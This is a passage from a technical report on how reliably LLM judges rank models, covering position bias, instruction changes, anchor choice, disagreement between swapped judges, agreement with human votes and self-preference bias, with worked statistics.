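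Raw inconsistency rates overstate the effect of answer order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of the pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% from Llama-3-8B. Some of those verdicts might also have changed if the judge had been rerun with the answers in the same order. To isolate the effect of order, the developer needs to measure how often the same judge changes its verdicts on the same pairs in such reruns.

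If every model's answer appears second and the anchor's first, as in Ayyagari's main experiment, a position preference raises or lowers all the win rates and can also shrink the gaps between them. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging removes the unfair advantage, but *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gaps are still too small. It models a judge's preference as a logistic curve whose slope, the judge's sensitivity, measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in quality. Let $D$ be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it picks the second. Averaging over both orders multiplies the true slope for nearly equal answers by $1-D^2$.

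Take a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, so that $D = 0.8$ and the factor is 0.36. Suppose that without this position preference, the judge would prefer the better of two answers 62% of the time. With it, the judge prefers the better answer 94% of the time when that answer comes first and 15% when it comes second, so the better answer still wins on average, but only about 55% of the time.

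Accounting for the order in which a judge sees the answers matters most when someone combines several judges and gives less weight to those that seem insensitive. On the original MT-Bench data, a statistical model of the verdicts that left out answer order ranked claude-v1 first, while one that included it ranked GPT-4 first, as human votes do.

The order of criteria in a rubric can also affect rankings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings of several answers to the same prompt under a fixed order of criteria and under a balanced mixture of orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias, the top answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts would make the effect on a ranking of models much smaller, unless the order consistently helps some models.

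### Changing the judge's instructions

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, October 2026) separated the effect of new instructions from the effect of rerunning the old ones. The experiment used 500 mathematics and coding prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, with fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders at temperature 0, choosing among five verdicts that ranged from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders made each prompt a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a win for o3-mini or a tie. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level.

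There were eight versions of the instructions. They combined Arena-Hard's own criteria or a set that puts accuracy first, reasoning before the verdict or the verdict label alone, and an optional line describing the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran the default version three times and the others twice, all on one day. The table shows the default and four of the alternatives:

| Instructions | Score | Outcomes that differ from the default's | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess |
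|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | | 21.2% | |
| With coding description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

The excess is the share of outcomes that differ from the default's minus the average of the two versions' rerun rates. For the label-only version, that is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2.

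Rerunning the default changed the outcome on about a fifth of the prompts but moved the score by only about a point, because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Most of the changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The outcome changed on 43% of prompts that another run had judged exactly level, but on only about 5% of those with the clearest preferences.

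Even a one-point change can affect a model's rank when many models have similar scores. Yorke scored the three default runs using Arena-Hard's own method and its published verdicts on 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th.

The accuracy-first criteria changed individual outcomes more than a rerun did but left the overall score almost the same. The label-only format had a much larger effect on both. It raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by 4.1 points, which moved it from ahead of o3-mini to roughly level with it. The lack of reasoning may not be the only cause, because the label-only version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for mistakes.

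The label-only judge is far more consistent across reruns, but Yorke had no answer key to check whether it is more accurate. One programming prompt did include examples that could be used to check the answers. On that prompt, an earlier run of the default judge gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples over one that passed them all, and a later rerun reversed the verdict.

The 21.2% rerun rate is far higher than any Ayyagari found. Yorke chose two closely matched models, so many prompts were near-ties. Each outcome also depended on two verdicts, either of which could change. A tie in one order and a slight preference in the other counted as a win, but treating such cases as ties lowered the rate only to 19.3%. Requiring the judge to reason first may explain much of the rest, since the label-only versions had rerun rates of 2% to 7%. The rate should be lower for models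 further apart in quality.

### Choosing another anchor

The strongest model makes a poor anchor for a benchmark, and so does a weak one, although designers may pick the first to set a high standard or the second as a simple baseline. If a share $w$ of the models beats the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose, the prompt separates about $2w(1-w)$ of all pairs of models. This is half when $w = 0.5$, 18% when $w = 0.9$, and zero when every model wins or every model loses.

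Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 prompts, so those prompts said little about how the others compare. The researchers measure an anchor's informativeness as the share of cases, over all prompts and pairs of models, in which the two models get different verdicts against it. It was 45% for o3, 51% for the weak Llama 4 Maverick and 61% for o3 Mini, the best. (These figures can exceed one half because the judge distinguishes slight wins from clear ones.)

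Each anchor's ranking was compared with the one the same judge produced by comparing every pair of models directly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.96 with Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 0.83 with Llama 4 Maverick and 0.82 with o3. Using Gemma as the anchor reversed the order of 5 of the 231 pairs of models, and using o3 reversed 21. The strongest and weakest anchors also tended to do worst with four other judges and on AlpacaEval.

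Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the human ranking from Chatbot Arena as a common reference to compare the effect of the anchor with that of the judge. When judges compared every pair of models, tau with the human ranking was 0.18 higher for the best of the five judges than for the worst. For a given judge, tau was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best anchor than with the worst. This somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

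They also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose that on the prompts where two models get different verdicts, the better model does better 55% of the time. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs

$$\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 617$$

such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dividing by the anchor's informativeness gives the total number of prompts:

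| Better model's share of the differing verdicts | Prompts with differing verdicts | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Even with the best anchor, 750 prompts are too few to detect the smallest of these differences, which corresponds to a lead of at most 6 points in win rate. With an average anchor, a test that only counts preferences needs 1,143 prompts, while one that also uses the strength of each preference needs about 930.

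The best anchor is a model of middling quality among those being compared, which for a leaderboard of frontier models means a fairly strong one. Developers can find a suitable anchor without running the full benchmark, because estimates of an anchor's informativeness from 10 prompts and at least three models correlated above 0.86 with its informativeness on the full benchmark. When only three models are being compared, no anchor is needed, because comparing all three pairs takes the same number of verdicts as comparing each model with an outside anchor.

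### Setting a change of judge against this variation

Ayyagari's ten runs also provide a baseline for comparing the judges with one another. On Arena-Hard, two runs by the same judge had an average tau between 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.98 for Haiku. Different judges agreed less:

| Judges | Tau on Arena-Hard | Tau on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
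| Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not completed |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not completed |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not completed |

A tau of 0.64 means that the judges disagree on the order of about 8 of the 45 pairs of models, and a tau of 0.42 means they disagree on about 13. Variation between reruns cannot explain that much disagreement. Prompt sampling cannot explain it either, because all the judges saw the same prompts, although a different set might have produced more or less agreement.

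The low values on Arena-Hard may have another cause. By a conservative count, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off about 13% of the answers there, and some judges may penalise an unfinished answer more than others. AlpacaEval had hardly any cut-off answers, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 agreed almost perfectly on it. Until someone regenerates the cut-off answers and the judges regrade them, the figures of 0.42 to 0.64 are weak evidence about how much judges disagree on complete answers.

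Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. Of the four that held for Gemini but not for every other judge, one failed because Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in one of ten runs. For the other three, at least one judge did not favour the expected winner in most of its runs. For instance, only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, which could reflect a preference for its own answers or the effect of the cut-off answers.

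An ordering that must hold in every run is more likely to fail with each added judge. If it only has to hold in most of a judge's runs, 13 of the 15 orderings pass under Gemini and 10 pass under all the judges.

In Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Rerunning GPT-4.1 three months later changed 20.0%. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the score by 4.0 points, about as much as the label-only format did with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

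## Whether the ranking holds when the judge model is changed

Published results on replacing the judge seem to conflict, largely because studies differ in how far apart the ranked models are, which judges they use and which statistic they report. Two of Ayyagari's judges agreed almost perfectly on one benchmark and much less on another. In other studies, rank correlations range from almost 1 to little better than chance.

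### Running the judge-swap test

1. Keep the prompts, answers, anchor and judging instructions exactly as they were.
2. Choose at least two more judges from other model families, and record their reasoning settings.
3. Have every judge grade everything, in both orders if the judging is pairwise.
4. Fit a separate ranking to each judge's verdicts, using the same method each time.
5. For every two judges, report Kendall's tau with its interval, the pairs of models that reverse, and whether the top model changes.
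6. Mark the reversals that exceed the noise floor.

The new judges should preferably come from model families that include none of the ranked models. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), for instance, Llama-3-70B as the only judge ranked itself and its fine-tuned successor first and second.

The comparison should use ranks, because judges use their scales differently. On one measure of realism in *MirrorBench* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges gave a system between 0.96 and 0.98, while other judges gave it about 0.8. The comparison also needs enough answers per system. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, had five more judges rescore answers the main judge had scored, but used only about 15 answers per system. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, each system's average has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

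The interval for tau comes from the paired bootstrap described earlier, which keeps all the judges' verdicts on each drawn prompt together. The report should also give the tau between two runs of the same judge for comparison.

A reversal is clear if the lead under each judge is at least two standard errors. Suppose that on 500 prompts model A leads model B by 4 points under one judge and trails by 3 under another, and that each lead has a standard error of 2.4 points. Neither lead reaches two standard errors, so the reversal is not clear. But the two results differ by 7 points. If the judges' results on single prompts have a correlation of 0.5, that difference also has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it is nearly three standard errors. The judges therefore do score the two models differently, although neither result establishes which model is better. With ten models there are 45 such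 differences to test, and about two would be significant at the 5% level even if the judges were interchangeable.

### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026), Han and Kim had five judges regrade Chatbot Arena comparisons, known as battles, that already had human votes. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses, judging prompt and analysis code before requesting any verdicts in the main sample.

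The battles date from April to July 2025. Han and Kim kept single-turn conversations in which the voter chose a winner, and drew 4,000 battles among nine models, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs. They ran each judge on every battle in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. They then used a Bradley-Terry fit to produce one ranking from each judge's verdicts and another from the votes. The judging fees came to about $157.

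They predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but would still rank the models much as the voters did, with a median tau above 0.8. The disagreement was as large as expected, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22. But tau with the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of only 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.72).

Nine models make 36 pairs, so a tau of $\tau$ means that $36(1-\tau)/2$ pairs are in the opposite order. The last two columns of the table cover the 23 pairs with a clear winner in the votes, meaning a win rate more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. They show how many of these pairs also had a clear winner under the judge, and how often that winner was the model that lost the vote.

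| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs, of 36 | Clear winner under the judge, of 23 | Opposite to the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
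| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.778 | 4 | 21 | 1 |

A random order would reverse 18 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking is hardly better than chance. Opus and Sonnet each reverse six pairs but clearly contradict the voters on only two, so most of their reversals probably involve models that either the judge or the voters could not clearly tell apart.

These taus compare judges with people, but they also bound how much the judges agree with one another. If one judge's ranking reverses $a$ pairs of the human ranking and another's reverses $b$, the two judges must differ on at least $|a-b|$ pairs and at most $a+b$. Replacing Haiku with Luna therefore reverses between 13 and 17 of the 36 pairs, which puts the tau between their rankings at 0.06 to 0.28. Replacing Haiku with Opus reverses between 4 and 8 pairs, and replacing it with Flash-Lite reverses at most 4.

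More verdicts from the same judge would not have solved the problem. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each pair of models and checked how often each judge's verdicts favoured the model that voters preferred. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably recovered the voters' preference with 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed at least 50 on 8 pairs. But Sonnet failed to recover it reliably at any sample size tested on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

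Random mistakes cannot explain Luna's result either. They would pull win rates towards 50% and leave most pairs unresolved. On average, they would produce a clear preference for the wrong model on less than one of the 23 pairs, but Luna had such a preference on seven. Han and Kim found that every judge's tau was within the range that random disagreements could produce, but a tau over nine models gives little information about the kind of error.

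The ranking from the votes is uncertain too, since ten of the 33 pairs had no clear winner. The votes also measure what visitors liked. The two larger Claude models agreed with the votes less than Haiku did, possibly because the larger models give more weight to correctness than to presentation, though Han and Kim did not test this.

Luna may have done poorly partly because it ran with reasoning turned off. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the models may depend on reasoning to different degrees. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing the Claude results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Leaving Luna out as well would raise the median tau only to 0.78, still below their threshold.

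### Requiring two judges to agree

A developer without human labels might accept a conclusion only when a judge from a second provider also reaches it. Han and Kim tested this rule with the three cheaper judges. Precision is the share of clear conclusions that match the voters', and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs that produce a conclusion.

| Source of the conclusion | Right | Precision | Coverage |
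|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 50% | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 96% | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35% |

Average precision rises by 10 points (95% interval 5 to 19), from 80% for a single judge to 90% for two that agree. The whole gain comes from screening out Luna's errors. A developer who started with Luna and required a second judge to agree would drop six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and keep all seven right ones. But a developer who started with Haiku and required Luna to agree would lose 15 correct conclusions and keep the only wrong one. Haiku and Flash-Lite make the same single mistake, so requiring those two to agree changes nothing.

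For any one pair of models, the developer can't tell which of these situations applies. Over many pairs, two judges that agree on only a third of the comparisons can't both be reliable, but their disagreement doesn't show which one is unreliable. A third judge may help identify it, though two judges can also share a preference that the voters don't have. A small set of human labels from the intended task is better evidence.

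### Evidence that rankings can be stable

A judge can get many single verdicts wrong and still rank models well if its mistakes partly cancel. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) evaluated judges by the rankings they produce instead of their verdicts on single answers. According to Han and Kim, the work covered 48 judge set-ups and showed that how well a judge assesses single answers can differ from how well it ranks models. A judge can also rank models worse than its accuracy on single answers suggests, since *JuStRank* warns that tests on single answers overlook a judge's bias for or against particular systems.

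Most of the favourable studies report Spearman's correlation instead of Kendall's tau. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same two rankings. Opus has a tau of 0.67 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking, while Haiku has a tau of 0.89 and a Spearman correlation of 0.97. Some of the apparent conflict between studies disappears when they use the same statistic.

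Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, had 12 judges rank 18 models and compared the results with the Chatbot Arena ranking. On Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3.1-70B had Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.94 with that ranking. Their Kendall's taus were 0.80 to 0.84, so each reversed 12 to 15 of the 153 pairs. The two weakest judges, both 7-billion-parameter models, had Spearman correlations of only 0.28. The correlation also depended on the prompts. Qwen-2.5-72B's was 0.84 on Arena-Hard but 0.49 on AlpacaEval. So the ranking survives a switch among the three best judges, but not necessarily a switch to one of the other nine, much as in Han and Kim's experiment.

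Two other studies replaced the judge directly. *Before the Action* (2026), which ranks systems by the research hypotheses they propose, repeated all its comparisons with a second judge. The two judges agreed on only 63% to 68% of individual verdicts, but their rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.95). One entry fell from 4th to 7th, and no other moved more than two places. The entry that fell was a reference built from the published papers, so the judges may have disagreed about its writing as well as its ideas.

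*ARE-bench* (2026), a November benchmark of research agents, compared a DeepSeek judge with a Qwen judge on 9,874 checklist verdicts. The two judges agreed on 93% of them, though Qwen passed 88% of the items and DeepSeek 82%. On a subset of 20 tasks, the rankings from these two and an earlier GLM judge had Spearman correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Among seven models, one or two swaps between neighbours would produce these values. Marking a checklist leaves less room for taste than deciding which answer is better.

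Some benchmarks use a consensus of several judges instead of relying on one. *FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority verdict of GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because it closely matched the majority verdict of nine judges. Comparing a judge with a consensus that includes it makes the judge look better than it is, so a fair test leaves that judge out of the consensus. If three judges' scores had equal variance and were uncorrelated, each judge's scores would still have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, with the average of the three. If the judges' scores correlated at 0.80 with one another, each would correlate at 0.93 with the average.

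Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, trained a reward model on the votes it had collected up to the end of April 2026, then used it in place of human voters to score models released later. These scores, which it calls AutoEval, had a ranking correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, the reward model identified the better model in a pair over 90% of the time when their ratings were more than 10 points apart, and always when the gap exceeded 15. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 10-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.4% of votes.

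This is strong evidence that a judge trained on a population's votes can predict how the same population will rank new models. It is weaker evidence about replacing one judge with another, because the reward model was trained on millions of votes from the population whose votes it predicts. Arena reports that it predicts them 8% to 10% more accurately than frontier language models do. AutoEval also uses the reward model only for the new model's battles and human votes for all other battles, so most of the leaderboard is the same in both versions.

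Other studies found less stable rankings. In the *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, changing the judge often reordered the models, and Spearman correlations with human panels were typically 0.35 or lower. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), a single randomly drawn judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in more than half of repetitions on one benchmark and in 20% on another.

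### The same errors with different models

A judge can rank one set of models almost perfectly and another poorly, even when its errors are identical for both sets, as in this invented example. The figures are percentage win rates against an anchor.

| Model | Judge's error | Spread-out set: true | Spread-out set: judged | Close set: true | Close set: judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 80 | 77 | 55 | 52 |
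| B | +2 | 70 | 72 | 54 | 56 |
| C | −2 | 60 | 58 | 53 | 51 |
| D | +3 | 50 | 53 | 52 | 55 |
| E | −1 | 40 | 39 | 51 | 50 |
| F | +3 | 30 | 33 | 50 | 53 |

In the spread-out set, every model keeps its place and tau is 1. In the close set, the judged order is B, D, F, A, C, E. Six of the 15 pairs reverse, the best model falls to fourth, and tau is 0.2.

Two models change places whenever the difference between the judge's errors on them is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$, a pair with a true gap of $g$ reverses with probability

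$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 2.5$ points, about the size of the errors in the table, this is 39% for a gap of 1 point, 8% for 5 points and 0.2% for 10 points. Over many draws of such errors, tau would average about 0.46 for the close set and almost 1 for the spread-out one.

Gao, Liu and colleagues found this effect in real data. They recomputed tau using only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs whose confidence intervals overlapped. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by 0.25 when they kept only pairs up to about 40 points apart. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, so people could still tell these models apart.

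A high correlation over a long leaderboard can hide uncertainty about the order of neighbouring systems. The 14 systems in *FrontierFinance* range from 20.7% to 56.0%, but GPT 5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all score between 46.3% and 46.8%. If a new judge reversed the order of these three and changed nothing else, Kendall's tau would still be 0.93. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to grade 17 representative models on Chinese university exam questions. Scores ran from 78.8 to 93.7, but three pairs of neighbours were less than 0.1 points apart. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers drew new samples of questions, which shows that sampling error was small but not that another judge would produce the same ranking.

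In Han and Kim's study, Luna sometimes disagreed with human voters even when the two models were not close. Voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs, choosing one model at least 60% of the time, and Luna clearly favoured the other model on seven of them. Errors that large would reorder many leaderboards with well-separated models.

### Where a judge's errors fall

Even with the same models, two judges with equal agreement rates can produce very different rankings. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain this with the Bradley-Terry model. If two items differ in strength by $\Delta$, reversing one verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by

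$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

When two items are close ($\Delta = 0.2$), both verdicts are almost equally likely, so a wrong one is weak evidence that the judge is faulty. When they are far apart ($\Delta = 3$), the better item should win 95% of the time, and a wrong verdict counts 15 times as much.

In a simulation, every judge matched human verdicts exactly 60% of the time. Some judges spread their errors evenly across all pairs, and others made more of them on distant pairs. The rankings became much less accurate as errors shifted to distant pairs, even though the agreement rate stayed the same.

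Tests with six small judges also suggest that a judge can be inconsistent on close pairs and still rank texts accurately. On 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both presentation orders 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings had nearly the same Spearman correlation with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma repeated its choice on 9% of close pairs and 46% of distant ones. Across the six judges and two sets of texts, ranking accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.90 with consistency on distant pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. With 12 data points, the second correlation can't be distinguished from zero.

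A developer choosing a judge to separate strong models from weak ones should therefore test it on pairs that people find easy, and not reject it for lacking a clear preference on hard ones. This advice doesn't apply at the top of a leaderboard, where nearly all pairs are close. Brocai and Becker note that close pairs matter more when the ranked models perform similarly. They also ranked texts rather than the models that wrote them.

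Two judges can rank models in opposite orders even if neither favours any model. According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a judge that treats all models' answers alike is enough to identify the ranking if answers are only right or wrong, but not if they have three or more levels of quality. With two levels, a model with accuracy $p$ has a pass rate of $f + (t-f)p$, where $t$ and $f$ are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The pass rate rises with $p$ if $t$ exceeds $f$, so all judges that meet this condition rank the models in the same order.

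Suppose that answers are poor, fair or good, worth 0, 1 and 2 points. Model A always writes fair answers and averages 1.0. Model B writes good answers 55% of the time and poor ones 45%, and averages 1.1. A lenient judge that gives fair answers a 2 scores A at 2.0, while a strict judge that gives them a 0 scores A at 0. Both score B at 1.1, because B writes no fair answers. Each judge applies the same standard to both models, but they disagree about which model is better, and adding prompts would not change that.

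### Whether agreement means correctness

For questions with definite answers, ranking models by judges' preferences gives largely the same order as ranking them by accuracy. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, ICML 2026) turned five benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA, GSM8K and BBH) into free-form questions. Five judges compared the answers of 10 to 27 models without an answer key, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned their verdicts into rankings. Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking was above 0.79 on every benchmark, and on four of the five only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order.

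Comparing answers was especially useful when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a weak judge that marked each answer right or wrong put 38% of model pairs in the wrong order. When it compared answers instead, this fell to 20%. A judge that does not know the answer to a question may still notice which of two answers is more plausible.

In about 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not determine which was better. A ranking from these comparisons alone still had a tau of 0.68 with accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for all comparisons. Apparently, the more accurate models also tend to write answers that judges prefer for other reasons. Superficial features strongly influenced these comparisons. Judges' preference for an answer fell from 81% to 29% when its text became repetitive, but this effect disappeared when exactly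 one answer was correct. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style and self-preference hardly changed the rankings.

These results show that several judges can agree because they all recognise correct answers, but agreement may have a different cause where no answer key exists. For essays or advice, more comparisons may depend on style, and a style that all the judges like may have little to do with quality. A developer who trained a model to please judges could also break the link between how accurate its answers are and how good they look.

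Unanimous judges often disagree with people. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team of 1,460 battles from 2026. When all twelve judges chose the same answer, the human voter chose it only 60.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement is voter noise. If 78% of voters prefer the more popular answer, as in the earlier example, the unanimous judges sided with the majority on about 69% of these battles. If voters split 65 to 35, the figure is about 85%. Determining which estimate is closer to the truth would require several votes on each battle.

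The same difficulty affects Han and Kim's own data. In battles where all three cheaper judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But voter noise alone could produce this pattern. If 22% of votes went against the majority, three judges that always sided with the majority would all disagree with the voter 22% of the time.

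## Finding judge bias and correcting the ranking

On the Arena-Hard leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 has a win rate of 79.0% under one judge and 49.1% under another, which moves it from 2nd place to 8th. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that this gap is much larger than the published margins of error of 2 to 2.5 points. The developer needs human votes on some of the same prompts, not just more prompts, to learn which win rate is closer to what people think.

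### Comparing judge and human scores by family

The developer subtracts each model's win rate among human voters from its win rate under the judge, then groups the differences by model family. In this constructed example the judge belongs to family A, and the figures are percentage win rates against an anchor:

| Model | Human voters | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 66 | 75 | +9 |
| A2 | 60 | 66 | +6 |
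| B1 | 62 | 67 | +5 |
| B2 | 44 | 42 | −2 |
| C1 | 58 | 62 | +4 |
| C2 | 40 | 37 | −3 |

The judge overrates its own family, A1 and A2, by 7.5 points on average, but after accounting for model strength, only about 2 of those points are left for family preference. It also overrates the strong models from B and C and underrates the weak ones. A straight line through those four models predicts that the judge would overrate A1 by 6.7 points and A2 by 4.4 because they are strong. Subtracting the 1 point by which it overrates the other models on average would ignore this effect and give a family preference of 6.5 points.

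Real judges show the same bias. Kargi and Salinas compared ratings from eight judges with human ratings of 55 models, and every judge tended to overrate strong models relative to weak ones. The correlation between a judge's error and a model's human rating ranged from 0.49 to 0.90.

Arena reported on 30 September 2026 that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that rate, a model whose answers people pick in 40% of battles would pick its own answers in 68%. Human votes are the right baseline because the model's answers may be good. But most judges are strong models, and a judge that overrates all strong models will also pick its own answers too often. Isolating self-preference therefore requires knowing how the judge treats equally strong models from other developers.

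In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) compared nine judges with expert human ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of other models in the same family. They criticised earlier studies for confusing real differences in quality with bias, or for assuming that judges and people spread their ratings over the scale in the same way.

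Small preferences take many votes to detect. If the judge and the voter disagree on a quarter of prompts, then with 400 votes on a model, the difference between its win rate under the judge and its win rate under voters has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Establishing a 2-point preference would take several models per family or several thousand votes.

### Separating self-preference from quality

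*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a fine-tuned model could recognise its own text, the more it favoured that text. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, asked whether this self-preference is harmful or only reflects the fact that stronger models give better answers. On questions with an answer key, one can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, so that any vote for its own answer is a mistake.

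It may still not be self-preference. A judge that failed a mathematics problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, and would often pick a wrong one whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Their measure is

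$$P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer}).$$

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only 20 points are self-preference. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers a 30.6% chance, 5.1 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

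Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers. So self-preference exists, but many earlier measurements of it were much too high.

Any preference that remains after accounting for the baseline may come from shared errors rather than from the judge recognising its own text. A judge may find its own wrong answer more convincing than another wrong answer because it contains a mistake the judge would make again. The distinction hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the judge's model gets undeserved credit either way.

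Open-ended questions have no wrong answers to match, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matches answers by quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer from such a pair and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not involve its answers. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. However, the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so many of the "equal" pairs probably were not equal.

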